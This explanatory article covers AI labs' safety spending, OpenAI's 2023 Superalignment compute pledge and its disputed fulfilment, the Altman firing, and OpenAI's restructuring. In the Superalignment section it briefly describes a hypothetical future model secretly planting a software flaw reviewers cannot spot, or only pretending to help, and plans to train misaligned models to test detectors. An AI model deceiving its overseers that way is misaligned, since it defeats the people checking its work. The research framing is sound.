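# How AI labs present safety spending after leadership and governance disputes

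## What is safety spending at an AI lab, and which disputes brought it into view?

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that an AI company assigns to making its systems safe. Frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the most capable level available, include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. These labs say they invest heavily in safety, but they differ on what they count as safety spending. Two disputes at OpenAI drew wider public attention to the subject. In the first, a group of senior researchers left to found Anthropic. In the second, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

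### What a frontier lab buys

Most of a frontier lab's money goes on compute, meaning time on specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion. Of that, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and development, $2.7 billion to compute for answering customers' requests, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Epoch AI based this estimate on press reports of the company's projections and calls it somewhat speculative. The figures for two Chinese labs, Minimax and Z.ai, are firmer because both had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Research compute was also their largest single cost, at 45% and 59% of expenses.

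Only a small part of research compute goes to the final training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to final runs. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. Safety researchers need the same chips, so running a safety experiment for a week leaves fewer chips that week for other teams, often ones trying to make the next model more capable.

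Labs keep buying more compute and still run short. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The Chinese business outlet TMTPost reported in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) that about half of that quarter's bill came from short-term deals, which cost far more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. A company pays that premium when it cannot wait for capacity. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's count.

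A research team needs compute to test which of its ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a team of fixed size would make about 27% less progress with half the compute and about 65% less with a tenth. The exponents describe AI software in general and may be wrong for safety research, some of which needs few chips. Still, a lab could hire and announce a large safety team but get little research from it because the team lacks compute, so headcount is weak evidence on its own.

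Outsiders might also be able to check a lab's compute. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that labs publish how they divide their compute, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

### Four activities under one name

When a lab talks about safety, it may mean research on future systems, testing before release, safeguards on products, or security. These require different resources and protect different people.

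People in the field usually think of safety work as research on future systems. Much of this research aims to prevent systems from acting outside their developers' control, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists among the risks of advanced AI as "loss of control." One branch, interpretability, studies what goes on inside a model. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors by Guo, Ao and colleagues, describes a May 2024 paper on interpretability work that no customer had ordered. Anthropic's researchers used an algorithm called a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret. They could then use these to steer the model or look for dangerous features.

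Before release, a lab tests what a new model can do, for example whether it can find critical software vulnerabilities on a large scale. The lab uses the results to apply its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Anthropic first applied Level 3 of its own scale with the Claude 4 release in May 2025.

Safeguards run alongside products already in use. The typical safeguard is a classifier, an additional model that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. It runs whenever customers use the product, so its cost grows with usage. A lab whose traffic doubles will probably spend much more on safeguards, even if it hasn't made safety a higher priority.

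Security means protecting the lab's systems, especially the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), from thieves and spies. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model with the safeguards off. Security money goes mainly to engineers and equipment, so a count of compute leaves most of it out.

Safeguards and security pay for themselves to some degree, since business customers hesitate to buy a product that leaks data or helps criminals. Research on future systems has much less commercial incentive behind it and depends more on support from the lab's leaders. A lab can therefore truthfully report a single figure for all four kinds of spending while funding very little of this research.

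*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for verifying a slowdown in AI development, includes a made-up example of a lab's disclosure. In it, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 4% to safeguard classifiers, and 4% to research with minimal effect on capabilities, where pure safety research would fall. Counting the classifiers as safety would double the lab's safety share from 4% to 8% of its compute.

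### A method that is safety work and product work at once

The boundary of safety spending is harder to draw within research. In April 2022 Anthropic published a method for training AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model gives several answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the most helpful or the least harmful one. The researchers use many such choices to build a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and they use its scores as a reward to train the first model further.

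The resulting models were safer and also better products. Guo and colleagues report that they matched or beat plain language models on tasks for which they had seen few or no examples. Safety and usefulness still conflict sometimes. A model that refuses every doubtful question is harmless but useless, while one that answers every question accurately will also answer dangerous ones, so much of the work is finding a balance that customers will accept. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates answers against a list of written principles, replacing work that human contractors used to do. That made a safety method easier to scale and presumably cheaper.

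A lab can fairly count money for such training as safety spending, because the work makes models less harmful and its inventors meant it to. Dean and Larsen's rule would exclude it. They class compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, because they worry that a lab under pressure to slow down would otherwise relabel ordinary development as safety research. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. An awkward consequence of the rule is that a safety technique no longer counts as safety work once it improves the product. The same classification problem affects any published safety share, including Anthropic's estimate for one week of July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that estimate, which put safety at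 about 6% of the company's research compute.

### Who has the power to decide

If the research with the least commercial pull depends on somebody wanting it, a lab's control structure matters. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured as a "capped-profit" company, with a ceiling on investors' returns, in order to raise capital. The nonprofit stayed on top. As OpenAI (2023) described the arrangement in November 2023, the nonprofit's board governed all of the organisation's activities, most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity. They owed their duty to the mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. (OpenAI has since restructured again.)

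Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, defines that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, though the founders will hold just over half the votes on most other matters. None of these arrangements sets an amount for safety spending. Directors have a duty to balance interests, which they could meet with a large safety budget or a modest one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the Trust looks like a good governance body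 but not an AI safety body.

Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has many other businesses and has the final say over the lab's budget. Alphabet reports to investors on the whole group, so outsiders have less information about the lab's spending. In an analysis of who uses the world's AI compute, Epoch AI counts the labs within Google and Meta among the best-resourced frontier developers, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

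### The split that produced Anthropic

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI soon after the 2019 restructuring. Guo and colleagues trace the later split to the tension that followed. Several employees feared "industrial capture", including Jack Clark, who worked on policy, and Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, left in December 2020. Fourteen other researchers eventually followed, including his sister Daniela, who had been vice-president of safety and policy. The group founded Anthropic in 2021.

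Amodei has explained the departure differently, with little mention of money. In this account, a group inside OpenAI came to believe two things while making the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The first was that models would keep improving as developers used more compute, with almost no end in sight. The second was that more compute would not by itself give a model good values, so something else was needed, "which is alignment or safety". People who shared both beliefs trusted one another and left to start a company.

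The two explanations are compatible, but they differ in what Anthropic had to prove. If commercial pressure was the problem at OpenAI, Anthropic had to show that it could take investors' money without giving in to their demands. If Amodei's explanation is right, it had to show that it was putting real resources into the something extra.

Anthropic's founding strategy made the second test hard to apply. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach summarises the strategy's reasoning that powerful AI is coming whatever cautious people do, so labs that care about safety must stay at the frontier, and their example will draw rivals into a "race to the top". By that logic, spending on the most capable models is itself part of the safety plan. Critics can reply that this would justify almost any budget. Dubach thinks the race to the top now conflicts with what Anthropic has become, a company that raised $124 million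 in its first large funding round in 2021 and that investors valued at $380 billion by February 2026.

### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive. It said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work. The word "safety" appears in the statement only in descriptions of the job of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive. The directors invoked OpenAI's mission but gave no example of what Altman had been less than candid about.

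The board had expected its chairman, Greg Brockman, to step down as chair but stay on as an employee. Brockman quit the same day, and three more people reportedly left after him, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Murati spent her two days in charge pressing for Altman's return. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, took over on 19 November and threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. By 21 November Altman had a deal to return, and most of the directors behind the firing lost their seats.

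Many observers saw the affair as a clash between caution and commerce, partly because of the role of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who co-led the safety team to which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power that July. Within days, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to review the episode, also concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted for the firing, said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

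In April 2026, a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some board members concluded from the memos that Altman could not be trusted with a role responsible for humanity's future. Amodei's memos suggest that distrust of Altman was also a factor in the earlier split.

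On balance the evidence suggests that the dispute was more about honesty than about any safety measure. Safety still mattered, because these directors believed the technology could be dangerous, which made a chief executive they could not trust a bigger problem than at an ordinary company. It is also hard to see how a board could oversee safety spending, or anything else, if it doubted what management told it.

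### Investors, customers and staff

Labs make their case to many people. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast about the investigation, discusses how Altman sells OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to the public. But a lab depends from month to month on investors, customers and staff, and each group wants to hear something different.

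Investors want to hear that the company will make money and that neither an accident nor its own board will destroy their stake. The worry about boards became vivid in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Investors can accept a mission if it does not cost too much. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as an attempt to satisfy them by claiming a grand purpose while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

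Customers want a model that keeps their data private and does not embarrass them, but they also want it to answer reasonable requests, so caution can reduce sales. Amodei has said of this trade-off that he would rather Claude be boring than dangerous, and that eventually "we'll get the best of both worlds".

Staff can quit, as Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and as nearly everyone there threatened to do three years later. Many joined for the mission and want to hear that it still guides decisions. Safety researchers also want to know whether they will get the chips to run their experiments.

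## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it dissolved the team it had created to lead that research. People familiar with the team's work said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI told US senators that summer that it was keeping the promise, which it described as covering safety work across the whole company, so much of the disagreement is about what the promise covered.

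### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment*, which Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, published on 5 July 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike were starting a team, called Superalignment, to solve alignment within four years for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might even lead to human extinction, and they admitted they did not yet have a way to control it.

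Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people to judge a model's answers, and Sutskever and Leike expected it to fail once models did work that people could not follow. In an interview that summer with Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Leike gave the example of a future model that helps to write a large program and might plant a flaw no reviewer would spot. People watching the model would not be able to tell whether it was trying to help or only pretending to.

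The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it at a huge scale to solve the harder problem. First, the researchers needed a way to train such a system on tasks that people struggle to judge, for instance by having other AI systems point out mistakes to the human judges, an approach known as scalable oversight. Then they had to check the result with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, they meant to deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether their checks detected them.

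All of this takes a lot of compute. A method for inspecting one part of a model is much more useful when researchers can run it on the whole model, and an automated researcher gets more done with more chips. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Leike described the strategy as turning compute into alignment. He said the team knew from the 20% commitment that it would have the compute if the strategy worked.

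OpenAI stated the commitment twice in the announcement, in slightly different words. Sutskever and Leike first wrote that they were starting the team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later they described the purpose as solving superintelligence alignment and added a period, saying that the 20% would be used "over the next four years". They called the new team their "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, some by developing methods and others by scaling them up for deployment. They also wrote that the team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing work to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation.

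Leike gave more detail in the two interviews. Filan asked why the figure was 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike answered that it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that people might doubt a much larger figure, since OpenAI also needed compute to train frontier models. "Secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to or had ordered. When asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it bought more, Leike said it would depend on how things went. He said the team might need much less than the promised amount, or might have to ask for more.

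Wiblin passed on a question from a listener who suspected that a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023 would soon look small. Leike thought it should be compared with what OpenAI had previously devoted to alignment, and said the increase was a lot more than threefold. When Wiblin remarked that such a new team must have a huge amount of compute per person, Leike replied that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team that was good at scaling things up might end up using much of it.

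OpenAI got a lot of credit for the pledge. Leike called it "the largest investment in alignment ever made" on X, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But many people took away a simpler and larger promise, without the words "to date", that seems to grow along with the company. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips the company had yet to buy. Wiblin, introducing the interview, told listeners that OpenAI was giving the project over 20% of its computational resources. In 2026 The Next Web was still describing the pledge as "20% of the company's compute".

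### May 2024

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Leike resigned within days and explained why in a series of posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

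Leike also complained about compute, as part of a broader disagreement with OpenAI over priorities. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him as writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made it harder and harder to get the research done. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and listed security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society among the neglected subjects.

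OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs in the company. Kahn (2024) reported this in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for the business magazine Fortune. OpenAI said the team's work would continue elsewhere in the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on the Saturday. According to Axios, they wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They said they did not know when future models would reach the company's safety bar for release and were willing to accept delays.

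Kahn took the reply to mean more emphasis on testing the models under development and less on theoretical ways of making much more powerful ones safe. That seems broadly right, given how much Altman and Brockman wrote about rigorous testing and tight feedback loops. But a copy of their statement posted online as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* also calls for "an enormous amount of foundational work" and includes scalable oversight among the hard problems to solve. Scalable oversight had been one of the Superalignment team's main subjects, so Altman and Brockman had not dropped the research agenda, at least on paper. Neither Axios nor Kahn quotes any answer from them to the complaint about compute.

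### How the team ran short

Kahn published his investigation four days after Leike's posts. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, or losing shares under the exit agreements OpenAI used at the time. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

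According to these sources, the team got its compute the same way as everyone else. OpenAI divided compute among its teams in a budget that it reassessed every quarter, and the Superalignment team's share was far less than a fifth. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers with a new project could also ask for extra chips, which OpenAI called "flex" compute. OpenAI routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn.

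The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the small budget, because the team was asking for more chips and the company's leaders said no while the team was still far below its promised share. A small budget in the first year could have had an innocent explanation. In July 2023 Leike didn't think that any existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to spend the compute wisely. In one early project, the researchers took existing collections of problems and classed a problem as easy if a small model could solve it. They then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on the whole collection, including the hard problems. A team at that stage might well have left most of its allocation unused.

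The shortage affected the research but didn't stop it. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. In the interview with Wiblin, Leike had been "pretty confident" that a team with a good plan for using more compute could get it, and he thought that if the problem ever came down to asking for more chips, "we've mostly won".

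Five of the sources linked the worst of the shortage to the board's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work after Altman came back, though he formally remained an employee until the following May. Some reports said he was co-leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this. They said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

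One source disputed this account, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. Both versions could be true if the shortage began early and later got worse, but they suggest different explanations. If the trouble mostly began in November, the team lost an internal fight after its most powerful member fell out of favour. The dissenting source's version reflects worse on OpenAI, because a shortage that began in July would mean the company failed to turn the pledge into a budget even while a co-founder on good terms with Altman was leading the team. In both versions, the team had to bargain for compute every quarter despite the public promise.

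Kahn's report doesn't give the share of compute the team received. It also covers only this team, so we can't tell from it whether other teams at OpenAI used compute on the same problem, though Sutskever and Leike had written from the beginning that other teams would contribute. There is good evidence that the Superalignment team itself was short of compute, because the anonymous sources agree with one another and Leike had said much the same under his own name.

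### What the 20% could amount to

One of the sources told Kahn that nobody had ever set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year for four years, or some uneven schedule. OpenAI could perhaps have given it "1% or 2%" for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. (Those low percentages are the source's example of a possible schedule, and do not describe what the team received.)

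The promise is unclear partly because "compute" can mean either chips or the use of chips over time. If OpenAI sets aside a fifth of its chips for four years, researchers can use those chips for the whole period. If it sets aside a fifth of what its chips can do in one year and spreads that amount over four years, researchers get a quarter as much. A company could naturally mean either by 20% of its compute.

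An example with invented numbers shows how much the readings differ. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total compute then tripled every year. OpenAI would have 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, or 4,000 in all. The percentages below are shares of OpenAI's total compute in each period.

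| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, every year | 20 units (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| A fifth of one year's work from those chips, spread evenly | 5 units (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1 unit (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
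| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 20 units (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

The most generous reading of the promise gives the team forty times as much compute as the least generous. The first reading, which is probably how most careful readers understood the announcement, comes to only 2% of OpenAI's compute over the period. Under that reading, the team would start with a fifth of the company's chips and end with less than a hundredth, without losing any, because the company's total would grow.

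These results depend heavily on the growth rate. Under the first reading, the promise would come to about 5% of compute over the four years if compute doubled each year, and about 1% if it quadrupled. Tripling is not an extreme assumption, since Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at roughly three times its 2025 budget. That comparison is in dollars, though, and the amount of compute a dollar buys changes from year to year.

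Two other details would make the pledge larger. Leike counted purchase orders as secured compute. If OpenAI had as much on order in July 2023 as it had in use, a fifth of the total would be 40 units a year once everything arrived, and the first reading would rise to as much as 4% overall. The announcement also did not distinguish research compute from the chips that run ChatGPT for customers. If half of the original 100 units went to customers, a promise of 20 units would take up 40% of what was left for research, in competition with the teams building the next model. The pledge would have been painful to keep, at least in its first year, which may help explain why the company's leaders were reluctant to hand over the chips.

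### The senators' question

On 22 July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating to safety research. The senators cited the original announcement and Kahn's investigation.

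They had, however, changed the promise in two ways. They left out "secured to date", so the pledge covered a much larger quantity of "computing resources" and was harder for OpenAI to keep. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with "research on AI safety", a broader purpose that made the pledge easier to keep.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he wrote that the company would continue to uphold its promise on computing resources. He again limited the 20% to resources that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023, and he replaced the four years with "a multi-year period". He still described the purpose as AI safety in general, writing that OpenAI had "always intended" the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one particular team. His answer on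 the 20% did not describe the steps taken or give the amount of compute used so far, which the senators needed to judge OpenAI's progress.

Altman restated the promise on X the next day. He wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company, and that it had said so the previous July. Read literally, this is a far bigger promise than Kwon's, because Altman did not limit it to the compute secured by July 2023. In the invented example, it would come to 800 units, compared with at most 80 under the original promise. Altman was probably summarising loosely. Still, within two days the company had given the Senate and the public different versions of the promise, and had presented both as the commitment it made in 2023.

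### Which readings fit the original text

Kwon was right that the promise was never for a single team. Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin within weeks of the announcement, long before any dispute, that the compute was for working on the problem. Critics who say the full 20% was promised to the Superalignment team claim more than the text supports. The mistake is understandable, because the new team and the 20% appear in the same sentence of the summary at the top of the announcement.

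The claim that the promise covered safety efforts in general is much weaker. OpenAI said in its announcement that the compute was for solving superintelligence alignment, and it described work on ChatGPT's safety, misuse and bias as separate and already under way. Leike made the same distinction in the interviews. He told Wiblin that fixing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and monitoring for abuse were important but belonged with the ChatGPT product. He told Filan that improving the alignment of current models had become a large project, involving probably more than a hundred people on other teams. If all of that counted, OpenAI could have met part of the pledge with work it was already paying for, and Leike could hardly have called the pledge the largest investment in alignment ever made.

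OpenAI's position has some merit, because work on current and future models overlaps. Leike hoped that his team's methods would help to align GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet built. A team that tested a new oversight technique on a model about to go on sale would be doing both kinds of work, and OpenAI could fairly count that compute toward the 20%. Counting the compute used for a filter that blocks abusive requests would be hard to justify.

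The difference can be very large in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, but it helps test the company-wide reading. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100 units of ordinary work, it takes up a sixth of the total. A company that monitored everything this way would be most of the way to using a fifth of its compute for "safety efforts" without doing any research on superintelligence.

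The words "to date" mean that the pledge did not cover a fifth of all future compute, and Leike confirmed this when he declined to promise Filan that the proportion would stay the same. Press reports that omitted those words were wrong, and so was Altman's description, if he meant it literally. Both Altman and OpenAI's critics have at times described a more generous pledge than the company made.

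The text is least specific about the schedule. Sutskever and Leike set a period of four years and no yearly minimum, so all three of the schedules that Kahn's source mentioned are possible. Under the loosest, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise. It is therefore hard to say that OpenAI had broken it by May 2024, when less than one of the four years had passed and nobody outside the company knew how much compute other teams were spending on the problem.

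Even so, the team planned to solve the problem by mid-2027, and a large delivery of compute in the final year would have come too late for most of the experiments it needed to run first. OpenAI had also broken up the group it called its chief bet, and was losing people who might have used the chips elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, gave Fortune (2024) an estimate that only about 16 of some 30 employees who had worked on the safety of human-level AI and beyond were still there by that August. OpenAI may have met the literal terms of its promise, but it did not give the researchers the assurance Leike had described in 2023, that the compute would be there when they needed it.

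OpenAI's compute has grown so much that keeping the promise would now take a much smaller share of it. In the invented example, a company that had delivered nothing for three years could provide all of the smaller amount, 20 units, with 0.7% of its fourth-year compute, or all of the larger amount, 80 units, with 3%. To show that it had kept the promise, OpenAI would have to say how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used on superintelligence alignment. Kwon did not give the senators either number.

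## How has OpenAI presented safety money since its restructuring?

Since mid-2024, OpenAI has presented its commitment to safety mainly through a board committee that can stop a release and through the charitable funds of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The largest sum is the $25 billion the foundation has committed to health research and what it calls AI resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with the risks of AI. This charitable money doesn't give OpenAI's own safety researchers more chips.

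### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month it disbanded the Superalignment team, to advise the full board on critical safety decisions. Its first members included Altman, other directors and several of the company's senior technical staff, so the committee included people whose work it was reviewing. In September OpenAI named as chair Zico Kolter, a director and Carnegie Mellon University professor, and said that Altman was no longer a member. A spokesperson later declined to comment on why Altman had left.

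The board also put the committee's powers in writing that September. The committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models, and it can require the company to reduce a risk before releasing a model. That power can force OpenAI to spend money. If the committee won't accept a release without a better filter against misuse, for example, the company has to pay for the filter or wait. But the committee has no budget to hand out, and its power to block unsafe releases is poorly suited to getting chips to researchers who study systems that don't exist yet.

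### The plan to end nonprofit oversight

OpenAI was meanwhile trying to change who controlled it. Its first plan would have turned the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit no longer oversaw. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in this case all of humanity. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also investigated.

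Opponents argued that a company answering to investors would eventually have to choose between their interests and safety. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, also doubted that the nonprofit would keep the same mission, because OpenAI had described the nonprofit's future work as "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

In May 2025 OpenAI gave way and said the nonprofit would stay in control. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI conceded no fault and wrote in a May letter to Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and that many of its critics' legal arguments failed when the facts were stated fairly (OpenAI, 2025).

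Some of those arguments were already in court. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, was suing OpenAI over its change from a charity to a business. The October 2025 agreement with California expressly did not affect other lawsuits, and Musk's went to trial in 2026. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz compares Musk's and Altman's accounts of their falling-out with the *New Yorker*'s reporting and finds Altman's more accurate, despite his low opinion of Altman's candour in general. The restructuring survived, and Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that the Foundation still controlled the company, which filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public.

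### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Jennings issued a statement of no objection. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that California would not oppose the plan in court, and said it had secured concessions so that "safety will be prioritized".

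OpenAI signed California's conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the state's attorney general, and Delaware's are nearly the same. Several of them concern safety:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- When the directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests at all.
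- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It has an effective right of approval over what the company does on safety, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Kolter, as the committee's chair, sits on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
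- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.

The second condition is stricter than the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. The conditions are also much easier to enforce than a pledge in a blog post, because OpenAI can't end the memorandum without California's written consent and a court in San Francisco settles disputes about it.

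The memorandum does not, however, set an amount of money, a number of staff or a share of compute for safety. It also leaves unclear whether the mission-only rule covers budgets. Releasing a risky model is plainly a safety issue, but directors dividing next year's chips between safety research and a new product could call that either a safety issue or an ordinary business decision. They would have to ignore profit only if they called it a safety issue. OpenAI could disclose its safety spending in the annual report, but it doesn't have to.

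Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever made the business follow its values (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board did try once, in November 2023, and most of the directors responsible lost their seats within days. The *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Delaware gave OpenAI until October 2026 to have two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board. OpenAI did not respond when reporters asked what would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

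Not For Private Gain was more positive, welcoming the mission-only rule as "a critical foundational requirement." That assessment seems right when the conditions are compared with OpenAI's first plan, which would have removed the nonprofit's oversight entirely.

### The $25 billion

At the time of the recapitalisation, the OpenAI Foundation made what it describes as an "initial $25 billion commitment across two programs", one for life sciences and curing diseases and the other for AI resilience. It has not published how much of the money will go to AI resilience.

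The commitment has no end date either. In December 2025, *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy) noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would grant the money. Six months later, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience programme, wrote only that it would come "in the years ahead" (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*).

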